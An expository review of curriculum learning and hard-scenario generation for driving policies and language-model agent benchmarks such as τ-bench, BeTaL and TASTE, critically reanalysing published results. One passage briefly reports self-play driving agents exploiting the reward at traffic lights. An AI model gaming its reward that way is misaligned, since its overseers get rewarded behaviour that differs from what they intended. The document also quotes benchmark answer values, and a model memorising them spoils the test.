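The tuned generator moved towards easy scenarios, mostly straight crossings with few other vehicles. This is probably because the regret estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, tends to stay low on a scenario until the agent has done well there at least once, and an agent early in training does well only on easy ones. The agent's returns rose during training mainly because the scenarios were easier. On 12 held-out scenarios, all three methods did about equally well at first, but later in training, agents trained with PLR or the tuned generator lost less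 performance than agents trained on random scenarios. Replay seems to have helped, but there is little sign that tuning the generator added anything.

*Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) builds on ACCEL, which requires a way to edit scenarios. It represents each intersection as a graph, with nodes at equal intervals along the road. A node can hold the car being trained, another vehicle, an obstacle or nothing. Edges show how the nodes connect and where each vehicle is going. An edit can change the trained car's destination, change another vehicle's type or speed, or add or remove a vehicle or obstacle. Because every node lies on the road, an edit can't put a car inside a building, but it can still produce a scenario that no driver could get through.

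The agent drove from camera images through intersections without traffic lights. The two baselines were a fixed set of scenarios and random scenarios, with the same number of training steps. These are the success rates on held-out intersections, where density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum:

| Traffic density | Fixed scenarios | Random scenarios | Edited scenarios |
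| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45% | 71% | 80% |
| 75% | 31% | 55% | 68% |
| 100% | 16% | 35% | 56% |

The agent trained with the curriculum also learned faster. Halfway through training, it succeeded in 50% of the densest scenarios, compared with 12% for the agent trained on random scenarios.

The curriculum's advantage over random scenarios grows with traffic density, from 9 to 21 percentage points. One likely reason is that the curriculum added vehicles as training went on and ended up with more than random sampling did, which gave its agent more practice in dense traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues didn't test replay without edits, so it isn't clear how much the edits contributed. Even the best agent crashed in 44% of the densest scenarios.

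### Replay over recorded traffic

Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*. Their system, CL4AD, runs in GPUDrive, which simulates hundreds of scenarios at once on a graphics card. The scenarios come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second recordings of real traffic. CL4AD trains by self-play, with a single policy controlling all the vehicles, up to 64 per scenario. Each vehicle must reach the place where its recorded counterpart ended up. It gets a reward for arriving and a penalty for hitting something or leaving the road, but neither mistake ends the run.

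CL4AD chooses scenarios with PLR's replay formula. Koprulu and colleagues tried seven scores:

| Type | Score | What gives a scenario a high score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regret | Average error size (the original PLR score) | Returns differ from the policy's predictions in either direction |
| Regret | Positive value loss | Returns exceed the predictions |
| Regret | Maximum Monte Carlo | Predictions fall short of the best return so far |
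| Success | Learnability | About half the vehicles reach their goals |
| Success | Strict learnability | About half do so without a collision or leaving the road |
| Realism | Path difference | Vehicles end up far from their recorded positions |
| Realism | Action difference | Vehicles steer and accelerate unlike the recorded drivers |

The success rate p in the learnability scores is the share of vehicles in a scenario that reach their goals, not the share of one vehicle's repeated attempts that succeed. If the same half of the vehicles fail every time, the scenario gets the highest possible learnability, 0.25, even though its result never varies.

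With 1,000 training scenarios, replay reached a 99% success rate on held-out scenarios in a billion fewer steps and 77% less time than uniform sampling. If a step took about as long with both methods, uniform sampling needed roughly 1.3 billion steps and replay 0.3 billion. Updating the scores took about 1% of the training time. With 10,000 scenarios, maximum Monte Carlo and action difference cut the number of steps by over 55%. With 80,000, learnability improved efficiency by 72%, although this result comes from only two training runs per method.

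Koprulu and colleagues also tested four fixed rules, which favoured scenarios with many vehicles, few vehicles, fast vehicles or vehicles far apart. Only the rule favouring many vehicles ever matched replay, and only with the training set of 80,000 scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios, replay reached 99% success 66% faster than that rule. The rule is therefore not a dependable substitute for replay, but its result weakens the case that a very large training set needs scores based on the agent's own performance.

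CL4AD's prioritisation was mild compared with earlier work. With β = 0.1, as in most of the original PLR experiments, the score term for the top-ranked scenario is about a thousand times that of the second. With β = 4, which CL4AD used for several of its scores, the top scenario's term is only 5.6 times that of the last out of 1,000. Koprulu and colleagues found that milder settings generally worked better as the training set grew. One reason is that in self-play, when some vehicles learn to drive better, their new paths create conflicts for others in the same scenario, so scores go out of date quickly.

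Another group's experiment suggests the benefit may be small late in training. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) took a policy already trained for 100 billion steps and trained it for another billion with a version of CL4AD's learnability curriculum. Its score on 1,000 highly interactive scenarios rose from 58.5 to 58.8 out of 100, compared with 58.7 after continued training with uniform sampling.

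The paper's own method, which reached 66.6, goes back to a point before a failure and tries again with a more cautious or more aggressive driving style. In most of the remaining failures, the car kept waiting until time ran out. Replaying such a scenario more often gives the car more practice in it, but doesn't by itself make the car try anything new.

### Dense and sparse traffic

In the experiment with 1,000 scenarios, Koprulu and colleagues counted the vehicles in the ten scenarios each score ranked highest. As training went on, the scenarios ranked highest by the regret scores increasingly had more vehicles than average, while those ranked highest by the success scores had sparser traffic.

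The second trend follows from the formula for learnability. If one of two vehicles fails, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one of 20 fails, it is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Late in training, failures are rare, so a sparse scenario with a single failure goes to the top of the ranking.

Some of this may be noise. If every vehicle fails independently 1% of the time, the average score is higher with 20 vehicles (0.009) than with two (0.005), but a single failure in one run can raise the score to 0.25 only in the scenario with two vehicles. A ranking based on few runs will therefore favour small scenarios even if training on them is no more useful.

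The original PLR score also rises when a collision penalty makes a run worse than predicted. With 1,000 scenarios, it gave the smallest gain over uniform sampling. Maximum Monte Carlo, which did badly in the 2024 audit, was the most reliable regret score across the three training sets.

Scores with opposite preferences for traffic density both beat uniform sampling, so no single density seems to explain the benefit. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lamarck's Driving School* that a scenario's difficulty and risk are poor guides to its training value. Their program trains copies of a policy on different mixes of scenarios and keeps the mixes that produce the copies that drive best. It used one set of scenarios to choose the mixes and another for the final test.

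In the successful mixes, fast, dense traffic came in the third of six stages and the last two stages had calm, well-spaced traffic, so the difficulty did not rise steadily. A fixed schedule based on these mixes scored 82.7 out of 100, compared with 80.1 for a method that generates dangerous scenarios and 78.6 for the recordings alone. But finding the schedule took ten times as many training steps as training with it.

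### Realistic driving and crash rates

Koprulu and colleagues also measured how closely the trained vehicles resembled human drivers, using the metrics of *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023). These metrics estimate how likely the recorded behaviour would be under the simulated policy. A policy scores well on leaving the road, for example, if its vehicles do so about as often as the recorded ones. These are the results after training on 1,000 scenarios, where higher is more realistic:

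| Metric | Recorded driving | Uniform sampling | Replay with the seven scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall realism | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.63–0.66 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Leaving the road | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.69–0.80 |
| Collisions | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.82–0.86 |

Uniform sampling kept the vehicles closer to human driving on the two map-based metrics, distance to road edge and leaving the road. The gap widened when the policy drove only one vehicle and the others followed their recorded paths, with scores for leaving the road of 0.80 for uniform sampling and 0.42 to 0.65 for replay. However, agents trained with replay stayed slightly closer to the recorded paths, with a smallest average distance of 9.2 to 10.1 m, compared with 10.3 m for uniform sampling.

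Koprulu and colleagues' explanation is that uniform sampling stays closer to the data distribution, but this can't fully explain the results. Learnability used one of the mildest prioritisation settings and had the lowest overall realism, while maximum Monte Carlo used a sharper setting and had the highest realism of the seven. Replay agents may also have learned to collect the reward sooner and then had longer to drift away from human habits. Comparing policies at the same success rate, instead of at the end of training, would help separate the two explanations.

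No method got close to recorded driving, because the reward doesn't measure how human-like the driving is. The two realism scores couldn't change this, since they affect which scenarios the policy trains on, not the reward it gets there. A curriculum can't fix other faults in a reward either. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found that their self-play drivers exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

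The realism metrics compare behaviour with recordings of human driving, so a vehicle can score poorly and still be safe. This includes the collision metric, which hardly differed between the methods and doesn't count crashes. The 99% success rate is also a poor guide to safety because it, like the ordinary learnability score, counts a vehicle that reaches its goal after a collision as a success. The public test recordings leave out most of the future, so the goals in the test lie only about one second of driving ahead, and collision and off-road rates near zero are much less impressive than they would be over eight seconds.

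Success and crash rates can also rise together. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewarded half the vehicles in training for making the policy less certain of how to drive the vehicles near them. Compared with ordinary self-play, this raised the share of vehicles reaching their goals from 99.64% to 99.72% and the collision rate from 1.92% to 2.25%. On a different set of recordings, where the other vehicles followed fixed paths and didn't react, each policy collided in about 9.5% of runs.

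The choice of other drivers matters even when they do react. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that self-play policies almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of themselves. In traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, their at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high, and training for up to 100 billion steps didn't close the gap. A crash rate measured in self-play is therefore weak evidence of how a policy typically performs among human drivers.

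### What each method needs from a simulator

Replay needs only a list of scenarios, a way to reload any of them and a score for each run. GPUDrive provides these because it identifies each scenario by the number of its recording. The program needs no description of what the recording contains.

ACCEL needs an operation that makes a small change to a scenario's contents, such as moving a vehicle, changing its speed or goal, or adding another vehicle, while keeping everything consistent with the road. Changing a recording's number doesn't work, because adding one to it loads an unrelated recording. The graph that Abouelazm and colleagues used allows suitable edits. Unlike replay, however, editing removes a good piece of evidence that the scenario is solvable, which is that real drivers reached all the goals in the recording.

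PAIRED needs a second agent to estimate regret and a generator that can create a scenario's contents from scratch. Generating five open values in a Scenic program is easy, but Koprulu and colleagues point out that GPUDrive would need a new scenario representation before a learned adversary could create scenarios.

Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, found a way round this by having the adversary drive. It starts from a recorded scene, takes over some of the vehicles and tries to make the student's vehicles collide. It must also show that it can drive all the vehicles through the same scene without a collision:

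adversary's reward = student's collisions − its own collisions + closeness to recorded driving

Like PAIRED's adversary, it gains nothing by creating crashes that it couldn't avoid itself. The last term discourages manoeuvres that would be unlikely on a real road. Zhang and colleagues report significantly fewer collisions in both ordinary and unusual traffic.

### Training and safety validation

A curriculum and a crash search both look for scenarios that go badly, but a learnability curriculum skips those in which every vehicle fails. It also drops scenarios once the policy has learned them, while a safety test must repeat old scenarios to check that the car can still handle them.

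Failures recorded during training can't be turned into a failure rate for the finished policy. Each CL4AD run updated its policy about 3,800 times, so the failures come from thousands of different versions. Reweighting by the known replay probabilities would correct for the choice of scenarios, but not for the changes in the policy. A simpler method is to stop training and run the final policy once on every scenario in a fresh list.

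Such a test covers only the recordings on its list. At nine seconds each, 80,000 recordings cover 200 hours of traffic, too little to contain many of the rare situations that cause serious crashes. Falsification and rare-event simulation can search beyond the recordings by varying the scenarios, but they then need the same tools for editing or generating scenarios as ACCEL and PAIRED.

Testing on hard scenarios can also change which system scores higher. Distelzweig and colleagues compared a self-play policy with PDM, a rule-based planner, in traffic governed by the Intelligent Driver Model. On the 1,000 most interactive scenarios, the self-play policy scored 45 out of 100 and PDM scored 24. On 1,000 scenarios drawn uniformly from the same recordings, PDM scored higher, 64 to 58.

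## BeTaL and TASTE, two generators of hard tasks for language-model agents

A driving simulator can detect a collision in any scenario, so a search can change the scenario freely and keep the same test for failure. But each customer-service task has its own correct outcome, which a program that writes new tasks must also work out. If the program gets that outcome wrong, even a capable agent will fail, so a low score can mean either that the tasks are hard or that their expected outcomes are wrong.

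BeTaL generates tasks for language-model agents by adjusting the settings of a task template until a model succeeds at a chosen rate. TASTE chooses a sequence of tool calls and then writes a customer's request that requires it. The resulting scores are averages over deliberately difficult tasks, so they give some evidence about robustness but don't measure each agent's own worst cases. They also don't measure typical-case performance, because neither method uses a deployment distribution.

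### Success in τ-bench

Both programs build on τ-bench, the simulated customer service desk by Yao and colleagues. In one of its retail tasks, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. However the conversation goes, the agent succeeds if its replies contain "54.04" and "41.64" and the return of the bottle is the only change to the database.

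This check is fast and objective, but it misses mistakes that leave no trace in the database. An agent that processes the return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy and still gets full marks.

The check also works only if each request has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, ran an agent on it, removed any ambiguity they noticed, and repeated this until they found no more. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates. Some errors remained despite this work. Another group later released a corrected version, τ-bench Verified, and *A Matter of TASTE* counts 8 of the 50 airline tasks as invalid before the corrections.

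Customers need an agent that works every time, so Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. An agent with three successes in four runs has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 50% and a pass^3 of 25%. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had a pass^1 of about 61% on the retail tasks but a pass^8 of only about 25%.

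### BeTaL's search for a chosen success rate

BeTaL stands for Benchmark Tuning with an LLM-in-the-loop. Dsouza and colleagues treat difficulty as a number to aim for, and look for the parameter setting θ with the smallest gap:

gap(θ) = |success rate on tasks generated from θ − target success rate|

The search uses one language model as the designer and another as the target, whose success rate it measures:

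1. The designer reads a description of the template, the allowed values, the target rate and a summary of earlier rounds, and proposes a setting.
2. A generator builds a small batch of tasks from this setting, with their correct answers.
3. The target model attempts the batch.
4. The program adds the setting and the measured success rate to the summary.

After ten rounds, the program returns the setting with the smallest gap. The target model was OpenAI's o4-mini, and the designers were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4.

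Besides the airline template, Dsouza and colleagues used two families of puzzles. In the arithmetic family, the model must find a series of operations that turns one number into another. In the spatial family, it must work out where objects on a grid end up after a series of moves and rotations. All three had the same four target success rates, from 25 to 90%.

The BeTaL paper compares BeTaL with a baseline adapted from prioritized level replay (PLR). In each round, the baseline is equally likely to draw a random setting or slightly alter one from a buffer. A setting enters the buffer if its gap from the target rate is at most 10 percentage points. The baseline uses this gap as its score because no agent is being trained. Because it alters settings, it is closer to ACCEL than to the original PLR.

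After the search, Dsouza and colleagues generated new tasks from each chosen setting and measured the gap again. These are the averages over the four targets, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Arithmetic | Spatial | Airline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay baseline | 13.1 ± 11.6 | 8.4 ± 10.5 | 21.3 ± 10.6 |
| BeTaL with GPT-5 | 9.0 ± 8.5 | 5.3 ± 12.8 | 13.2 ± 10.3 |
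| BeTaL with Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.8 ± 10.5 | 7.4 ± 5.5 | 7.7 ± 5.2 |
| BeTaL with Grok 4 | 8.3 ± 4.3 | 5.0 ± 8.1 | 10.3 ± 12.4 |

The published range of 5.3 to 13.2 points comes from the results with GPT-5 as designer. Dsouza and colleagues describe BeTaL as two to four times better than the baselines, but with GPT-5 it was only about 1.5 times better than replay. BeTaL's average gap was smaller than replay's in all nine comparisons, which is encouraging, but the intervals overlap in every one.

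Part of the remaining gap is due to small batches. The final airline test had 50 tasks per setting, so chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly 5 points even if a designer found settings with exactly the right success rates.

The search itself is also prone to chance errors because it used only 30 airline tasks per round. Suppose the target is 25% and a setting has a true success rate of 35%. About one time in six, the target model will solve seven or eight of the 30 tasks, and the setting will look almost perfect. Picking the best of ten such measurements favours settings that came close to the target by chance. The same bias arises when testers choose and score the worst levels from the same runs. With GPT-5 as designer, the average airline gap was 5.3 points during the search and 13.2 on new tasks.

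The designers also adjusted settings in response to differences small enough to be noise. In one airline search that aimed for a 75% failure rate, Claude Opus 4.1 noted a failure rate of 70% with four actions, two passengers and two bags, and again with five actions, two passengers and three bags. It then tried four actions with three bags to get slightly more failures. That setting lies between the two that had given 70%, so there was little reason to expect a higher rate. With 30 tasks, the standard error is also about 8 points, so the search could hardly distinguish 70% from 75%.

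Settings tuned on o4-mini transferred fairly well to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models had similar success rates on the airline tasks. On the puzzles, Claude and Gemini were further from the target rates than o4-mini, but the tasks meant to be harder generally remained harder. Dsouza and colleagues conclude that the settings test general abilities rather than exploit one model's weaknesses. That is plausible for a template with parameters such as the number of passengers, but they tested only two other models.

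### Different routes to the same success rate

A target success rate sets how often the model should fail, but not why. In one arithmetic search, o4-mini had solved every task and the target was 25%. Grok 4 proposed squaring an integer eight times in a row, which turns 40 into a 411-digit number. This may well lower the success rate, but it tests a model's ability to handle enormous numbers as much as its ability to work out a sequence of operations.

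The gap is also an average over a batch, so it doesn't measure the difficulty of individual tasks. A batch in which half the tasks are trivial and half are impossible meets a 50% target exactly. Learnability would score every task in that batch zero, because it uses each task's own success rate. BeTaL could therefore produce a benchmark that has the intended average but is poor at separating strong models from weak ones.

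Dsouza and colleagues assume that the generator's answers are correct. In their printed airline example, the customer asks for flights from New York to Detroit on 25 May, but the list of correct actions includes a search for flights from Phoenix to Dallas on 18 May. The example includes a note that the agent should follow the customer. A flight search doesn't change the database, so this mismatch wouldn't affect a score based on the final database. The same mismatch in a booking would make the task impossible to pass, and the parameter search would count the resulting failures as difficulty.

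The template also limits which rates are reachable. The airline and spatial tasks had their largest gaps at the 90% target because even their easier settings were hard for o4-mini.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 designed the parameters as well as choosing their values. It added the customer's cooperativeness and how much information the customer gives at the start. For the two harder targets, some gaps were below 2 points. For the easier targets, the gaps reached 24.4 points with GPT-5 as designer and 23.3 with Opus, compared with 15.6 and 13.3 for the human-designed parameters.

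### Tasks built from tool sequences

TASTE (Task Synthesis from Tool Sequence Evolution) varies the order of tool calls, the database records and the customer's behaviour, rather than a fixed list of numerical parameters. *A Matter of TASTE* applies it to τ²-Bench, which adds a telecom desk to the airline and retail desks and lets telecom customers use tools themselves, for example to restart a phone. The resulting test, τᶜ-bench, has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks, the same numbers as the corrected version of τ²-Bench.

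TASTE builds a task in five steps:

1. **Sample sequences.** A simple statistical model proposes sequences of up to 15 tool calls, choosing each call based on the previous two.
2. **Select varied ones.** The program draws 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones together and takes the most central sequence from each group.
3. **Write a base task.** A language model, Gemini-3-Flash, invents a customer with a clear request and the necessary database records.
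4. **Check it.** The program runs the correct tool calls, another prompt looks for conflicts with company policy, and an agent with hints tries to solve the task.
5. **Make it harder.** Gemini-3-Pro rewrites the customer's instructions and adds misleading records, without changing the correct tool calls. The program then checks the task again.

The model in step 1 learns from sequences that Gemini-3-Flash has labelled plausible or implausible. The weight of each possible next tool is

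weight = (frequency in plausible sequences / frequency in implausible sequences)^T

where both frequencies refer to how often the tool followed the same two calls. Suppose that after an agent looks up and cancels a reservation, the next call changes that reservation in 2% of plausible sequences and 20% of implausible ones. If issuing a certificate has frequencies of 20% and 10%, its ratio is 20 times as high. With T = 1.5, the value used to draw the 2,000 sequences, it is about 90 times as likely to come next.

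The judge accepted 6.7% of airline sequences when tools were chosen uniformly at random, and 86.7% after the sampler was trained. The sampler learned what the judge accepts, which isn't the same as what real customers ask for. In one retail task, the customer requests the list of product categories three times, once after claiming to have closed it by accident, because the sequence contains three calls for that list.

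In the base version of one airline task, the customer supplies both reservation numbers and makes each request in order. In the harder version, the customer withholds the numbers, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file, and falsely claims Platinum membership. The customer also demands $150 in compensation because three people were supposedly delayed, but the correct amount is still a $50 certificate.

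The new tasks use the tools in more varied ways. The 50 tasks in the original airline set had 30 different tool sequences, and in the new set all 50 sequences differ. The share of short tool combinations that are unique rose by up to 111%. The edit distance, a weighted count of the changes needed to turn one sequence into another, rose by up to 124%, but longer sequences have more calls to change. Relative to average length, the edit distance fell in all three domains, from 1.3 to 0.7 per call for the airline, so the share of unique combinations is better evidence of variety.

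TASTE spreads its tasks more evenly over the available tools, but real customers probably need a few tools far more often than the rest, so the greater variety doesn't make the tasks more representative.

### The fall in scores

These are the pass^1 scores on the corrected original tasks and on τᶜ-bench, with Gemini-3-Flash playing the customer:

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
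| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.72 → 0.34 | 0.88 → 0.44 | 0.90 → 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.54 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 → 0.49 | 0.92 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 0.49 → 0.41 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.53 → 0.48 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.50 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.27 | 0.40 → 0.38 |

Gemini-3-Flash's pass^1 scores fall from 0.72–0.94 to 0.34–0.61. The paper's headline reports a fall from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61, which leaves out the 0.72 and includes a pass^3 score, the 0.28 on the airline tasks. The corresponding pass^3 score on the original tasks was 0.68. The headline figure of "up to 80% worse" is also a pass^3 result, for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The largest fall in pass^1 is 74%, for Qwen-32B on the airline tasks.

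The paper gives no error bars. With 50 tasks in each airline set, the standard error of a difference between two scores can be as large as 10 points. Gemini-3-Flash's 38-point drop is far too large to be due to chance, but the 8-point drops for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-3.1 could be.

Changing the simulated customer can affect scores as much as changing the tasks. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, Gemini-3-Flash's score on the new airline tasks rose from 0.34 to 0.56, while the GPT-5.2 agent's score fell from 0.49 to 0.34.

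### Longer tasks and difficult customers

*A Matter of TASTE* attributes many high scores to saturation, meaning that a benchmark has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between good agents. Testing this claim requires separating the effects of several differences between the two sets of tasks. The new tasks are longer, their customers are less cooperative, their databases contain decoys, and some may be defective.

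Longer tasks alone could lower success rates a lot. The shortest successful runs averaged 4.7 tool calls on the original airline tasks and 10.6 on the new ones. If an agent got each call right 95% of the time, independently, its success rate would fall from 79% to 58% with no change in its ability. But length explains little of the fall in telecom, where the average rose only from 6.6 to 7.6 calls and Gemini-3-Flash's score still dropped from 0.90 to 0.55.

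Comparing base tasks with their harder versions gives better evidence, because both require the same tool calls. In airline and retail, two agents' success rates were 36 to 55% lower on the versions that Gemini-3 had made harder. The whole fall for Gemini-3-Flash in the table is about as large, at 53% for airline and 50% for retail, so difficult customers and decoys probably account for most of it. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two causes.

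It also shows that the size of the drop depends on which model writes the harder versions. When GPT-5.2 rewrote the same tasks, success rates fell by only 16 to 37%. The researchers chose Gemini-3 because its versions were harder.

Within τᶜ-bench, success was about 30% lower on longer tasks and 43% lower on tasks with a high share of calls that change the database. The paper presents length and the share of such calls as ways to control difficulty. However, the prompt for step 5 specifies more tricks for longer tasks, and at least one for every call that changes the database. Both comparisons therefore include the effect of the tricks.

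An extension to AppWorld, in which agents write code that operates everyday apps, removes the simulated customer altogether. These are the percentages of tasks completed in a single run, with 24 original tasks and 50 in each of the other sets:

| Agent | Original tasks | TASTE base tasks | Harder versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 86 | 56 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0 | 84 | 50 |
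| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2 | 84 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7 | 84 | 54 |

The base tasks were much easier than the originals for DeepSeek-3.1 and no harder for the other models, apart from a negligible difference for Claude. Building tasks from sampled sequences therefore didn't lower the scores by itself. The step that made the tasks harder lowered them, even without an uncooperative customer. That step used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3-Flash as targets, but the two DeepSeek models' scores also fell, by 29% and 36%, so the added difficulty isn't specific to the targets.

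Missing information may make a task less difficult than the number of demands it combines. In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested agents in simulated rooms where, for example, an object may be too heavy for one agent to lift. Agents succeeded 85–96% of the time when the instruction said exactly what to do and 29–53% when they had to infer a constraint from their surroundings. But the low range comes from tasks that also combine tools, teamwork and several steps. When the instruction merely stopped mentioning the need to cooperate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, compared with 52.5% on the combined tasks. Weaker models lost more from that change alone. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 82% to 63%.

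These results support a narrower claim than the TASTE paper makes. Agents that do well with short, clear requests can do much worse when customers mislead them and the database contains decoys. This lack of robustness is real, but the drop in scores doesn't show that the original scores were wrong for cooperative customers, or that saturation caused them. Gemini-3-Flash had a pass^3 of only 0.56 on the original airline tasks with itself as the customer, so that set was far from saturated. Applying step 5 to the original short tasks would show how much of the drop comes from the tricks alone.

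### A hinted solver compared with PAIRED's antagonist

Defective tasks could also explain part of the fall. TASTE's main check for defects is the agent with hints in step 4. This agent receives the correct tool calls in shuffled order, with some of the arguments hidden, and must recover them by talking to the customer. If the agent reaches the correct database state, the program keeps the task.

The researchers tested this check on original τ²-Bench tasks whose defects were known from the corrected version. The check passed none of the 8 defective airline tasks and, judging by the reported rates, about 2 of the 9 defective retail tasks. It rejected 25% of the valid airline tasks and 17% of the valid retail ones. Of the retail tasks that passed, 97% were valid.

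The paper concludes that any task that passes the check is almost certainly valid, but that depends on what share of the tasks being checked are defective. Only about a tenth of the retail tasks in the trial were. If half of the newly generated tasks were defective and the check worked as it did for retail, about a fifth of those that passed would be defective. The other checks in step 4 reduce this risk by an unknown amount.

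The hints can also hide ambiguity. Suppose two flights fit the customer's request but the answer key contains only one. The hints may reveal which flight to book, so an agent with hints passes, while an agent without them has to guess and fails about half the time. The researchers also read all 15 tasks that no agent had solved and found every one valid. That check helps rule out impossible tasks, but it would miss an ambiguous task that some agents solved by luck.

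In PAIRED, the evidence that a level is solvable comes from the antagonist, which plays under the same conditions as the protagonist. Its success therefore shows that an agent can solve the level without extra information. But the antagonist can show this only for levels it has learned to solve, which ruled out the mazes with keys. Hints let TASTE keep tasks that the same model would fail without help. Success with hints shows that the correct outcome can be reached, but the request may still lack the information needed to identify that outcome.

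For the same reason, the difference between hinted and ordinary success rates isn't an estimate of regret. Part of that difference comes from the hints, which no ordinary policy has.

Both methods also depend on how capable the solver is. TASTE discards tasks that Gemini-3-Flash can't solve even with hints, including valid ones. The abilities of the agent that writes the tasks also limit how hard it can reliably make them, according to *A Decade in a Day* (2026), which builds tasks for agents that use desktop software.

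Other generators rely less on a single model. For GroundAct, Wang and colleagues used automatic rules, human annotators and an agent with complete knowledge of the environment, and kept 1,500 of 2,100 scenarios. *AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) generated 100 small game worlds and kept 65. Its program checks that the goal is reachable and discards any world in which a weaker model consistently beats a stronger one. The second check removes worlds with nearly random rewards, but it could also remove worlds where the weaker model really is better, which would build the expected ranking into the test.

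### Newer generators and newer models

Most of the models in these experiments have since been replaced. Dsouza and colleagues tuned their tasks on o4-mini in 2025, and the strongest agents in the TASTE experiments were Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exact scores are now mainly of historical interest, but newer models' scores fall similarly on newer generated tasks.

*ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also starts from sequences of tool calls but takes the links between tools from records of real use. Two tools are linked if, for example, an agent passed the output of one to the other. The program follows these links at random, executes each call, and goes back a step if a call fails. A language model then writes a request that the completed sequence would satisfy. To confirm that the calls work, the program replays the sequence from the start and keeps the task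 if it passes every check. Three expert reviewers then judge whether the request makes sense, and at least two must approve the task for the benchmark.

Dong and colleagues used this method to make harder "Pro" versions of AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, and of τ³-Bench Banking, a customer-service test. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Model | AutomationBench | Pro version | τ³-Bench Banking | Pro version |
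| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.2 | 26.3 | 51.5 | 35.7 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 50.8 | 24.7 | 46.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 49.7 | 24.0 | 55.2 | 29.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | 29.3 | 18.0 | 37.1 | 12.2 |

The standard scores come from a public leaderboard, so small differences in how the tests were run may contribute to the falls.

Dong and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to longer and more frequent tool use. This fits AutomationBench, where the models' average calls per task rose from 27–44 to 56–61. It fits banking less well, because the averages there rose only from 23–32 to 27–36, but success rates for the seven models tested fell by 14 to 26 points. As in TASTE's telecom tasks, something other than length must have made the banking tasks harder.

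ToolSpace also generates training tasks for reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues gave each candidate task to a model 16 times and kept it only if one or two attempts succeeded. Such tasks have a learnability of about 0.06 to 0.11, well below the maximum of 0.25. Training on 653 of them raised the model's average score on seven benchmarks from 41.0 to 43.2. Dong and colleagues didn't compare this with training on tasks that the model solves half the time.

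## Estimating rare failures of language models

To estimate a crash rate with importance sampling, a tester weights each run by D(θ)/q(θ), which requires knowing how likely each setting is in real use. For a chatbot, the setting is a user's request, and nobody can write down the probability of a particular request. The model's answers are also random, because it usually samples each token, but anyone with full access to the model can read the token probabilities exactly. Importance sampling is therefore much easier to apply to randomness in the answers than to randomness in the requests.

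Researchers have used artificial distributions of requests and logs of past conversations to estimate failure rates, which are a measure of typical-case performance. They have also extrapolated from small samples, mainly to predict the worst request a model will meet, which is closer to measuring robustness.

### Rare outputs on an artificial distribution

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined their own eight input distributions. Each draws tokens (words or parts of words) independently from a fixed list, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest score. A "failure" occurs when the model outputs one particular target token.

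They ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, through each of three small models to measure the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 targets per distribution, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method got about 65,536 model calls, so plain sampling would usually fail to produce a given target even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. ITGIS makes helpful tokens more likely at each position i:

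qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T)

Here pᵢ(x) is the token's original probability, sᵢ(x) estimates how much it raises the target's logit on average, and T controls how strongly that counts. The program draws a batch of inputs, updates the estimates from the model's gradients, and repeats. MHIS instead scores whole inputs, so it can pick up combinations of tokens. It makes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time, so that it visits each input x with probability

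q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(target's logit on x / T)

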